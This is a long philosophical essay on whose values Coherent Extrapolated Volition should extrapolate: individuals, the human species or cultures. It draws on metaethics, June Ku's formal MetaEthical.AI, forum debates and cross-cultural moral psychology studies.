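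Williams starts from a person's existing motives because he thinks a reason must be able to explain what someone does. In his example, from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist, he has no reason to on Williams's account, however important the tradition is to his family. Williams also doubts that deliberation has sharp limits, because it includes imagining what an option would be like, which can create new desires and remove old ones. It may therefore be vague what a person has reason to do.

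In "Moral Realism" (1986), Railton explains what is good for a person using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation. What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take his place. In this case, Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids. Railton bases Lonnie-Plus on Lonnie himself because he thinks a person's good must be something that could attract that person, at least if he were rational and well informed.

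Lonnie-Plus's wishes for himself may differ from his wishes for Lonnie, and CEV needs the same distinction. A Fred who knew where every diamond was might lose interest in diamonds but still want the present Fred to have one. Arbital later defines CEV by what extrapolated people would want the AI to do, so they can advise their present selves. The 2004 phrase "our wish if we knew more" is less clear about this.

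In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis gives an account of value itself. To value something, he says, is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Of the three theories, his is the closest to Yudkowsky's use of second-order wishes. It also involves other people, because Lewis takes "we" to cover the speaker and those with similar dispositions. He leaves open whether that includes all human beings. If Ines and Marta would still differ after vividly imagining both the brother's life and the stranger's, they don't belong to the same "we" on this question.

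These theories give the individual view some support on the choice of base. Each explains why an ideal should have authority over a particular person by deriving the ideal from that person's own motives. A species template doesn't explain why it should have authority over someone who rejects what it implies. But none of the three theories was written as a rule for running the world. Railton's advisor can tell us what is good for Lonnie, but not what to do when Lonnie's good conflicts with someone else's.

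Arbital is more exact than these philosophers about timing. What is right for a person at a given moment is whatever extrapolating their mind at that moment would produce. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right, because your word "right" already refers to the extrapolation of your mind as it was before the pill. You would just want something other than what is right. Later tampering therefore can't change moral truth, but moral truth still depends on the mind someone has when the AI extrapolates it. If Ines's extrapolation differs from Marta's, the theory implies that they mean slightly different things by "right".

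### June Ku's formal version

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI turns a theory of this kind into a program for an idealized computer. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku (2019) defends writing it in setlX, a language close to the notation of set theory, whose compiler can catch mistakes that would be easy to miss in philosophical prose.

The program's first task is to find beliefs and preferences in a physical description of a brain. It looks for a decision algorithm that the brain carries out, along with a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. Leaving sensory input aside, let $T$ take a brain state $b$ to the next one, let $D$ do the same for the algorithm, and let $f$ be the translation. The program requires that

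$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

for every brain state. Letting the brain change and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. For example, if $f$ translates some pattern of neural activity as a wish for a banana, then whatever the brain does next must translate into what a decision maker with that wish would do next.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku's program favours the one that describes the brain's behaviour most compactly, gives it coherent probabilities and goals it pursues effectively, and explains as much as possible in terms of decisions. This is Ku's answer to the objection that a complete brain scan would not label any state as a preference. On this account, a preference is whatever functions as one in the best overall interpretation. This answer is reasonable, but Ku, not the person, sets the standards for "best". If someone's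 thinking is incoherent, a charitable interpretation may make it seem more coherent than it is, before the person's own wishes have had any influence.

The program must also determine what the brain's concepts refer to. It starts with sense data, each of which refers to its own occurrence, and builds more complicated concepts from them through logical and causal relations. It can then interpret a preference about brothers as a preference about certain people in the world.

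Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) uses second-order wishes, separating decisions about what to do from higher-order decisions about what to value or how to decide. A brain has a utility function, or ranking of outcomes, for each kind. To find someone's rational values, the program makes the best possible higher-order decisions by that person's own higher-order standards, then follows the resulting changes in their ordinary values.

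Ku first tried to extract the higher-order standards and apply them directly, but decided that brains were too messy for this. The later version simulates all the ways in which a person might go on from the present. Each continuation $k$ of person $i$ ends with some utility function $u_{ik}$, and the program gives it a weight $w_{ik}$ that depends on three things. One is how well the continuation satisfied the person's higher-order standards. Another is how likely it was. The third is what Ku calls agential identity, which falls when values change for unrelated reasons such as noise, bias or mere association. Without it, the program might end up with the values of a stranger who happened to develop from the same brain. In simplified notation, the last two stages are

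$$u_i^* = W_1(\{u_{ik}, w_{ik}\}), \qquad U = W_2(u_1^*, \dots, u_N^*)$$

where $W_1$ combines one person's possible futures into that person's rational values, and $W_2$ combines the values of all $N$ people into a goal for the AI.

Because Marta exempts her loyalty to her brother from argument, continuations in which an argument ended that loyalty would do badly by her higher-order standards and get little weight. Such continuations would get more weight for Ines, who wants arguments to be able to do this. If the program works as Ku intends, $u_i^*$ differs between the two women because of a fact about each of their brains.

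Ku uses a social welfare function for both kinds of combination. The function takes many rankings and returns a compromise. Ku compares the compromise among people to a center of gravity. A questioner pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether someone would prefer the median outcome or a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have people's utility functions rank gambles as well. The same questioner objected that the compromise depends on which outcomes count as the same, because merging two outcomes changes the distances between people's rankings. Ku replied that the initial version assumes a given way of describing the world, perhaps taken from the AI's own model. So even if everyone's rational values were known, how the AI divides up the possible futures could affect who gets their way.

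Another questioner doubted the idea of distortion, because much of what makes people unique might be distortion of this kind, and people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste. Ku replied that the program doesn't contain a list of biases. A change in values is a distortion only if it happens without serving the person's own higher-order standards. Someone can therefore keep a strange taste unless those standards count against it. This protects individuality a good deal, though less for someone whose higher-order standards are few or vague.

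Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) led to a further exchange about how anyone could use such a definition. Ku accepts that a scaled-down AI would make its best guess from ordinary data about humans instead of scanning brains, but wants it to have an accurate concept of what it is trying to approximate. The AI might learn from Marta's speech and behaviour that she wants to help her brother, but it would less often learn whether she wants that loyalty to withstand arguments against it, since the question rarely comes up.

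A defender of the species view has cited MetaEthical.AI as a CEV-like proposal that depends on neurobiological facts, but those facts are about individual brains. Ku doesn't believe in norms that apply to all possible agents, but expects shared evolution to produce a large overlap among humans, with some subtle differences from development and environment. That overlap is a prediction about the program's output, and nothing in the program would remove the differences if they turned out to be larger.

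The same defender cites PRISM, a framework Anthony Diamond published in 2025 that fits the species view better. Diamond draws on cognitive science and moral psychology to divide moral concerns among seven "basis worldviews", ranging from survival reflexes to broad, integrative outlooks. An AI using PRISM works out a response to a moral problem from each worldview, looks for a balance among them, and then deals with the remaining conflicts. The facts about cognition that Diamond relies on are supposed to hold for people in general, so the AI doesn't need to read Marta's brain or find out how she wants her values to change. Her situation could still affect its answer as part of the moral problem.

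### Whose second-order wishes govern

Extrapolation can change second-order wishes too. Marta now wants her loyalty exempt from extrapolation, but she might not if she were better informed. The AI has to know which of these wishes to follow before it can finish extrapolating her volition.

A commenter in *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* argues that an AI should start by carrying out people's actual values, and that promoting extrapolated values that conflict with them would be wrong. If someone wants a blue box that contains something deadly, the AI doesn't need to consult an improved version of that person. The wish for the box conflicts with the person's present wish to stay alive, and the AI can handle this like any other conflict.

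This works well when a present wish rests on a plain mistake about means, but less well when a second-order wish rests on a mistake. Suppose Marta exempts her loyalty only because she believes, falsely, that people who question one obligation end up honouring none. At present she clearly wants the exemption, but she also clearly dislikes being wrong, and she has probably never considered which should take priority.

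For many people, there is even less evidence of how they would want their values extrapolated. A participant in the discussion of Habryka's essay says that many people in every country have no interest in reflecting on their values. The AI could work out what they would say about extrapolation if asked, but their answers may depend on how the question is worded. Infants are an extreme case, which Ku avoids by including only adult brains. As Yudkowsky observes, nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that the infant should become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might produce something very strange.

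Giving the improved self authority is circular, because the AI would need to know what counts as an improvement before it could find the self whose standards define improvement. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky advises readers to get used to recursion in moral questions, since most of the work lies in handling it properly. He had already proposed a way to handle it in his 2004 essay on CEV. You can't define "flongy" by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier, since you would already need the definition to answer, but you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The process has to start with the current self. The self that is wiser by the first definition can then choose a new one, and so on, while the AI keeps track of the increasing distance from the person who exists now. Yudkowsky says that the order of evaluation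 cannot be recursive, but it can iterate into a steady state.

So the present self governs the first step, each improved self governs the next, and the process ends when a self would choose the standards it already has. This removes the logical circle. But the present self has less control than it may seem to, because the first step already includes more knowledge and faster thought, which the programmers chose. Most people would probably accept these improvements, but Marta might say that there are things about her brother she would rather not know, and the AI would have to decide whether to respect this before or after telling the simulated Marta what they are.

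The order in which the AI makes these changes can determine where Marta ends up. If it first corrects her false belief about people who question their obligations, she drops the exemption, hears the argument about strangers, and may come to agree with Ines. But if the AI applies her exemption first, and she meant it to cover anything that might weaken her loyalty, including facts about other people's loyalties, then the simulated Marta never learns that her belief is false and keeps the exemption. Both results can be stable, because while Marta has the exemption she also protects it from being reconsidered, and once she has dropped it she has no wish to get it back.

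People can also deliberately steer their reflection toward a particular steady state. A commenter on Habryka's essay describes someone who foresees that reflection would soften a hatred, and so reflects in a way that makes it permanent. People could do the same out of loyalty, faith or love. If second-order wishes have authority, it is hard to say why a wish to control one's own reflection should have none. The objection that such a person isn't really reflecting relies on a standard of good reflection that the person may not share.

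Sometimes a person's existing wishes don't favour any one result. Another commenter in that discussion imagines someone who values the feeling of heat in the mouth without knowing that both high temperature and chilli can cause it. On learning this, the person could value temperature, spiciness, both or neither, and each choice would be consistent with everything they wanted before. They might ask which value they would have acquired had they known the difference earlier, or give some weight to several answers, but their earlier wishes would still leave the choice open.

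Yudkowsky has said that where an extrapolated person has multiple attractors, the AI should keep satisfactory options open and not decide the matter itself. In Marta's case, it could pay for her brother's retraining, save the stranger, and let her make up her own mind about family loyalty over the next fifty years. This seems right for most undetermined wishes, and it means the individual view doesn't need a unique steady state for every person. It works less well when the undetermined wish is about the extrapolation itself. The AI must either hear the argument on Marta's behalf first or honour the exemption first, and if her two volitions support different successors to the procedure, the one that takes effect may close off the other. The AI can avoid this by counting her as undecided, but then her strongest wish about how to be extrapolated has no influence.

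Novikov grants that his version needs a "seed" algorithm for resolving contradictions, since otherwise the AI would never produce an answer. A reader asked how a model of human values could judge its own methods better than it judges ordinary questions. Novikov replied that an AI unable to revise its way of combining and extrapolating values would keep the designers' first guess forever. He also worries that groups might alter themselves to care intensely about one issue so that the AI would give it more weight. His AI would consult people's wishes about this too, and he expects it to find that they want only genuine changes in values to count.

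But a group that altered its values could also alter its idea of what counts as a genuine change, and its members would then sincerely tell the AI that nothing was wrong. To prevent this, designers could follow Arbital and use each person's mind as it was at a particular moment, before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. But by then Marta would already be a grown woman with firm opinions about family, most of which she had learned from her mother.

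## The view that society and culture are part of the source

On the society view, Marta's mother and the town where Marta grew up partly explain what she would want on reflection. People learn from those around them what they owe a brother and what counts as a good reason to change their minds about it. An AI that extrapolated Marta's whole mind would start from what she had learned this way. If she had grown up elsewhere, it might reach a different volition.

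A mild form of the view is only that culture supplies many of the values people start with. This form is compatible with the individual view. A stronger form is that culture also supplies some of the standards people use to correct their values.

*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes a dispute about what counts as better moral reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages and put reasoning from abstract principles at the top. People in individualistic societies use such principles more readily than people in collectivist societies, who appeal more often to convention. Kohlberg thought something in the collectivist way of life held back moral development. His critics say that he mistook a Western trait for a universal one, and that other moralities are just as sophisticated but start from a different idea of how a person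 relates to society. An AI that had to decide whether a simulated person was thinking better would have to take a side in this dispute or find a standard that avoids it.

On both forms of the view, the AI can't simply read human nature off a brain and extrapolate that. Let $M$ stand for a person's development, which turns human nature, culture and individual traits into an adult mind $m_i$:

$$m_i = M(n, c, g_i), \qquad v_i = E(m_i)$$

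The AI can scan only $m_i$, the individual mind. If nature and culture contributed separate parts to that mind, the AI could still recover human nature, $n$, by subtracting culture's part. But the two may be inseparable, like the contributions of width and height to a rectangle's area. For example, a universal disposition to absorb local norms doesn't lead people to condemn anything until a group supplies the norms.

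*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* offers some evidence for a disposition of this kind. It reports substantial evidence, across five small-scale and two large-scale societies, that people condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approve of it. This pattern may well be typical of the species, yet people who share it will give different verdicts if they live under different authorities.

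### The forager and the computer scientist

Alexander Kruel (XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong) argues in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011) that what people want depends on their circumstances. He contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end up with every cell off. Kruel says the same hunter-gatherer might, in other circumstances, have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. According to Kruel, each set of values is what the person wants in those circumstances, and there is no further set that the person "really" wants.

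One commenter replied that Kruel had mistaken means for ends. Most mathematicians work on the problem because they enjoy the puzzle or want the status that comes with publishing, rather than for the sake of having solved it. Someone could therefore go from feeding a tribe to proving theorems without any change in basic priorities. On this view, new knowledge creates new wants but doesn't change the priorities behind them, just as Fred goes from wanting box A to wanting box B while still wanting diamonds. Another commenter added that a want can depend on circumstances and still be a fact about the person. The AI would have to work out the general principles the forager would use to decide what to do in each situation, which is harder than finding a single answer but not impossible.

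The strength of these replies depends on how broadly we describe what generates people's wants. The forager and the scientist probably both have curiosity and a desire for status. But people can win status by raiding their neighbours or by publishing proofs, and an AI couldn't work out which to encourage from the desire for status alone. A narrower description, such as a desire for the respect of people who value bravery, would guide the AI better, but the scientist might not share that desire. The species view needs a description that fits both people and still determines what the AI should do.

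Kruel gives a harder case, in which learning to think better changes a person's goals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Kruel imagines someone who is inclined to cooperate but, after studying game theory, defects for the larger payoff. He asks whether the theory helped this person reach his goal or deleted one of his goals. A commenter answered that a player who cares about the other person has no reason to stop cooperating. In the commenter's view, game theory should change the player's mind only if it shows him a better way to get what he already wants, and if it changes his mind otherwise, he has confused himself.

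This seems right for an ideal student, but real students learn game theory through examples that somebody chose, from teachers who may admire hard bargaining. The facts may be the same for every culture, but an AI that simulated the forager's education would also have to choose which examples to give him and when.

### How societies differ in conduct and judgment

Economists had run hundreds of experiments in which people gave up money to be fair, but nearly all the subjects were university students, so it was unclear whether this fairness was typical of humans in general. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran these experiments in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Three of the societies were made up of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers.

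One of the experiments was the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to an anonymous responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Students most often offer half, and their average offer is 40 to 45 percent. They refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time.

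People did not behave as pure self-interest predicts in any of the 15 societies, but their behaviour varied much more across societies than it does among students. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average, while whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, offered more than half. Henrich and colleagues found that average behaviour was more generous where people dealt more with markets and where everyday work rewarded cooperation more. These two factors explained a substantial part of the variation between groups, while a person's age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict how they played.

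This supports the society view as an explanation of how people behave. It is weaker evidence about what they value, because the players may have understood the unfamiliar game by comparing it with something they knew. A whale hunter may treat the money like a shared catch, while a Machiguenga farmer may treat it like a windfall that nobody expects him to share. Both could believe that people should keep to the customary terms of a joint venture. The forager's defenders could then say that only the circumstances differ.

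Judgments of wrongdoing are closer to values. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested the common belief that people everywhere consider a wrongdoer's reasons. They asked 322 people in eight small-scale and two Western societies to judge short stories about theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. The person acted on purpose in some versions and by accident in others. According to a summary by Medical Xpress (2016), all ten societies gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, and the two Western ones gave them more. But Barrett and colleagues also report cases in which intention made no difference. They suggest that the pattern seen in industrialised societies may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than something inherent in human moral judgment.

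If this account is right, culture has shaped a standard that people use in reflection. Suppose an extrapolated Fred looks back on a fire he started by accident. His judgment of himself would depend on how much he thinks an accident excuses the harm, and on this account he would have learned that partly from his society.

Not everyone accepts the interpretation. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, said that the work had serious weaknesses in theory and method. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, had already shown how easily an observer could misread such a case. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring a catastrophe that harms innocent people and that the whole community has to repair, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Malagasy people understand the role of intention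 perfectly well, including in incest, though an observer might conclude that intentions don't matter to them. Astuti and Bloch argue that people there are thinking about two things at once, the couple's blame and a more troubling question about what society would be like. A single score for how bad the act was would mix the two.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. Western legal systems, for example, can fine a shop for selling unsafe food even if the owner didn't know it was unsafe. All societies may therefore be able to consider intentions but differ in when they set them aside.

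McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, tried to change people's judgments. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people avoid speculating about what is in other people's minds, participants judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the experimenters first got them to think about thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. This resembles a very small extrapolation, and both sides can use it. It fits the species view because the Yasawans could evidently reason in the way that North Americans do. But the experimenters chose what to draw their attention to, and the Yasawans and the North Americans might disagree about whether thinking about thoughts is an improvement or an outside influence.

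### Rules that almost every society accepts

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for moral rules that societies share. They started from the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and derived seven rules from it: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly and respect other people's property. They found 962 judgments of such behaviour in ethnographic records from 60 societies, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

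In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to another 196 societies, using software that counts words associated with each rule. They again found most of the seven rules in most societies, in every region, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words is cruder than reading passages, but the software's results agreed reasonably well with the earlier coding by hand.

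This is impressive evidence that the same kinds of behaviour win approval nearly everywhere. But the method considers one rule at a time, so it doesn't show that societies agree about what to do when rules conflict. An official who gives a job to his cousin helps his family but may be unfair to the other applicants. Of two societies that accept all seven rules, one may call this a duty and the other a crime. Seven rules can be ranked in $7! = 5{,}040$ ways, and there is even more room for disagreement because people may rank them differently in different situations. The rules also leave much unspecified, such as who belongs to the group in "Help your group" and how to treat people outside it.

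In a larger study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In one version, someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the diverted trolley stops only because it hits that person. In the last, someone has to push a person off a footbridge into its path. In every country, people found diverting the trolley most acceptable and pushing the person least acceptable. But the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot between countries. It tended to be lower where people can't easily leave their relationships and form new ones, perhaps because people who are willing to sacrifice someone seem dangerous to have as friends.

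*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a horticultural population in Nicaragua, although that explanation might lead us to expect close-knit villages to reject them. Humans seem to share something in how they compare these cases, but it doesn't determine which sacrifices they accept, and nobody can yet reliably predict that from the type of society.

### What twins show about individuals

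Twin studies ask why people within one society disagree. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, a greater similarity between identical twins suggests genetic influence. Let $r_I$ and $r_F$ be the correlations between identical and between fraternal twins. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation associated with genetic differences, is

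$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F)$$

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins' at 0.43, for example, heritability is 0.44. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) used the answers of several thousand American twins to 28 political questions. It attributed 43 percent of the variation in overall conservatism to genes, 22 percent to environments that twins share, such as their family, and 35 percent to everything else, including measurement error. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (Hatemi and colleagues, 2014) combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and also found genetic influence on nearly every measure of ideology.

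Results for moral attitudes are less settled. *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith et al., 2017) found little evidence that people inherit their scores on a standard moral questionnaire. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2023) used a different statistical model on 2,020 people from two twin samples, and estimated heritability at 49 percent for concern about individuals and 66 percent for concern about the group.

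Such findings give the individual view some support, because people raised in the same home and country differ in their moral and political attitudes partly for genetic reasons. But the findings don't measure the influence of culture as a whole, since both twins nearly always grow up in the same one. If everyone in a country learned from their culture that charging interest is wicked, that belief would add nothing to the variation among the country's twins. A heritability estimate also applies only to the population studied, and it could change if that population's schools or newspapers changed.

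None of this evidence, from games, dilemmas, ethnographies or twin studies, measures an extrapolated volition. People who disagree today might agree if they were better informed, and existing agreement might also disappear. Most societies approve of deference to superiors, for instance, but many people might give it up once they had thought about why they defer.

Defenders of the species view can therefore accept all the findings. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it asked whether changes in human values over time are mostly progress or mostly drift. Vladimir Nesov, a forum participant, replied by separating people's preferences from the moral principles they endorse, which he regards as their imperfect knowledge of those preferences. A caveman from 40,000 BC and an American of today endorse very different principles, but Nesov expects their preferences to be very similar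 because their cognitive architecture is. Another participant objected that this treats culture as a negligible part of cognitive architecture, which they doubted. Surveys of endorsed principles can't settle the matter, but it would help to run experiments like the one in Fiji for much longer and with several kinds of reflection, to see whether the views of people from different societies become more similar.

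### Extrapolating one cultural cluster at a time

If cultures would still disagree after extrapolation, designers could stop seeking a single volition for everyone. Sołoducha (2022), in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" for machines such as self-driving cars. He thinks people won't trust a car whose ethics came from a committee, but would have more reason to trust one whose rules reflected their own culture's preferences.

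His model is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected nearly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. The characters varied in features such as age, sex, social status and whether they were obeying the law. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much it changed the chance that respondents would spare a character, averaged over the other features. This gave each country a profile of nine numbers. They grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their profiles into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern.

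Respondents in all three clusters preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and Western respondents were less tolerant of pedestrians who broke the law than Southern respondents were. Here too, people seem to share some rules but weigh them differently.

Sołoducha treats the survey as a continuation of CEV because he understands extrapolation statistically, as generalising from the answers of a sample. Yudkowsky's extrapolation is a prediction of what people would want if they were better informed, which even a survey of everyone on Earth would not provide. The survey may not even capture what people want now. The Moral Machine made respondents choose between two groups, and the psychologists Bigman and Gray found that nearly all of about 2,000 Americans and Britons preferred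 to treat people equally when they had that option. The Moral Machine team replied that its own data could also reveal a preference for equal treatment, and that preferences about gender, for example, came close to it.

A designer could repair the proposal by extrapolating each person first and combining the results within each cluster $k$:

$$\mathrm{CEV}_k = A(\{v_i : i \in k\})$$

This version uses Yudkowsky's kind of extrapolation but does not produce a single answer for humanity. That may not matter for traffic rules, which already differ between countries, but it matters a great deal for the climate or the creation of new kinds of minds, where one cluster's choice affects all the others. The designer would then need a rule for settling disputes between clusters, which is the original problem of CEV with three parties instead of eight billion.

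Grouping people by culture could also disadvantage some people within a cluster. Ines and Marta grew up in the same town, so any cultural grouping would put them together, which wouldn't help whichever of them was in the minority. Migrants and travellers raise another difficulty, because it is unclear whether a car should follow its owner's culture or that of the place it is driving through. Sołoducha asked 34 students, who split almost evenly. When he asked how local the rules should be, 47 percent chose the country over the city, the province or the continent, but the questionnaire didn't offer his three clusters as an option. He presents the survey only as a rough indication and suggests building machines that can adapt to either preference, though someone would still have to decide who may change the setting.

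Extrapolating each cluster separately might also preserve disagreements that contact would remove. Nobody in the simulated West would hear the best arguments from the simulated East, so the clusters might continue to disagree only because the designer had separated them.

### Values that exist by accident

In a reply to cousin_it, a forum participant called jimrandomh argued that we should reject a value our culture holds if it exists only because of a historical accident and status quo bias (the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place), and if any society without it would reject it after hearing it explained.

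In a hypothetical village, the eldest son inherits the whole farm. The custom began three centuries ago, when a tax penalised divided farms. The tax is long gone, but the villagers still feel that dividing a farm is shameful. An AI could tell them about the tax and ask whether they would adopt the custom today if their grandparents had always divided the land equally. If they said no, and not just because switching would be difficult, they would have reason to think that only habit supported the custom. Most people don't believe that a rule is right merely because it is old, so the villagers could correct the custom by their own standards. After extrapolation, they might agree with a village across the valley that never had the tax. For customs like this, the procedure would remove the effect of culture, as independence by convergence requires.

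cousin_it objected that the argument would prove far too much, because it would let us throw out every value not directly linked to reproductive success, and perhaps those as well. Another participant asked whether what remained would be enough to count as a volition. jimrandomh denied that the argument had this consequence, and the second condition does protect some values. Parents love their children because of an evolutionary history that could have gone differently, but no society would reject that love after hearing it explained.

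Other values are less certain to pass the test. Many Finns want the Finnish language to survive, and they want this because of where they were born. People in Peru don't share this wish and wouldn't acquire it if a Finn explained it to them, but they might think it perfectly reasonable for Finns to have it. Whether the wish passes depends on whether "reject" means refusing to adopt a value oneself or condemning it in others. Under the first meaning, the AI would discard most of what makes one culture different from another, while under the second, many cultural differences would survive.

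Religious belief is another test of the argument. A participant called DanArmak pointed out that many believers know they would worship a different god if they had been swapped at birth, and that this doesn't weaken their devotion. Another replied that such knowledge does move people, at least those raised in a religion that claims to be true for everyone, but that few people really have it. The universal claim seems important, because if I believe something about the whole universe only because of where I was born, and people born elsewhere are equally confident of the opposite, I have some reason to doubt it. Someone who tends a family shrine out of love for her grandparents makes no claim that people elsewhere contradict, so knowing that she would have had other grandparents in another family doesn't give her the same reason for doubt.

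The argument can also beg the question. If the villagers think that a custom needs a justification besides its age, an AI that drops the custom on their behalf is following their own standards. But they may believe that their ancestors' choices bind them whatever the ancestors' reasons were. The AI would then need a premise that they reject. Calling their attitude a bias wouldn't establish that premise, because the dispute is about whether tradition has authority. Consulting other societies wouldn't help either, since their members would judge by what they had learned at home. If each village condemned the other's rule of inheritance, and both rules had begun by accident, the test could reject both and leave the villagers without a rule for dividing a farm.

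The requirement that people still hold their values after learning where those values came from also has a history. A society that reveres its founders might reject this requirement even after it was patiently explained. A defender could answer that anyone who reflected well enough would accept it, wherever they grew up. That may be true, but the answer assumes that good reflection leads people from different cultures to the same standard, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

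## What Yudkowsky's own writings support

Yudkowsky never explicitly chose among the three views. His writings best fit the individual view of the extrapolation base, in which the AI starts from each person's actual mind, including what their culture has put there. But he also writes as if he expects human nature to give those minds a great deal in common, and a reader who treats that expectation as part of the definition will arrive at the species view.

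### A model of each mind

The most direct evidence is in the questions and answers at the end of the 2004 essay. Christian Rovner asked whether the AI would treat the volitions of past and present humans as a data set and look for trends to extend. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of "a detailed model of each individual mind", as detailed as the extrapolation required. The AI would approximate the ideal result of putting new knowledge into someone's mind, having them sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

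In the same answer, Yudkowsky suspects that most individual details will turn out not to matter, which fits the species view. But the two accounts give the AI different reasons to ignore a detail. On Yudkowsky's account, it could ignore Marta's exemption for family loyalty if it predicted that the exemption would not affect what humanity agrees about. On the species view, it should ignore the exemption even if it did have an effect, because the exemption is not part of the human template.

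Other passages also suggest that coherent extrapolated volition is derived from individuals. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions, so the AI needs many volitions to compare. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" requires the AI to check whether Fred wants a particular desire included, and only Fred's mind contains the answer. When Rovner worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to learn about the right from Rovner, because he perceived it and no other record of it existed. Yudkowsky then discussed what would happen if most of extrapolated humanity did not perceive the right, which could hardly happen if the right were part of a template that all humans share.

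Samantha Atkins suggested that a rare person's vision might make a better goal than the collective's. Yudkowsky asked how the AI could know what "better" meant without looking at her. He wrote that the extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self", because your volition can't guide the process before it has been worked out. On the species view, by contrast, the AI would mostly look past the current self to find the template. He also disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because if even the best people aren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

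Yudkowsky's refusal to start with a separate wish for every individual concerns what the AI does with people's volitions after working them out, so it isn't evidence against the individual view. In the earlier notation, he was rejecting a choice of $A$, which doesn't conflict with feeding individual minds into $E$.

### Humane nature

The phrases that best support the species view come from the essay's account of its aims. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were. He wants to defend humane nature, and his list of the good things in humanity includes love, fairness, moral argument and juvenile mischief. He thinks that extrapolating volition seeks out "the light in human nature", but says he is not sure of this.

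Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says he thinks there is light in us somewhere, but he leaves open whether CEV as an initial dynamic will find it. If he had defined CEV as whatever follows from the light in human nature, he might have doubted that the light exists, but not that CEV was looking for it. So he treats the light as something he hopes will come out of the procedure, and the AI could extrapolate everyone correctly and still miss it.

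"Humane" also depends on what people wish they were, and people may wish for different things or not know what to wish for. Yudkowsky says that someone's uncertainty about what kind of person to be could affect millions of their other decisions. Extrapolating the wish to be better can therefore increase the spread of a volition as well as reduce it. He thought this wish looked culturally universal, but he based that on intuition and called his reasoning worthless.

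His criticism of short lists of moral principles gives the species view firmer support. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he says, and he pictures what people value as a sum with one term for each:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

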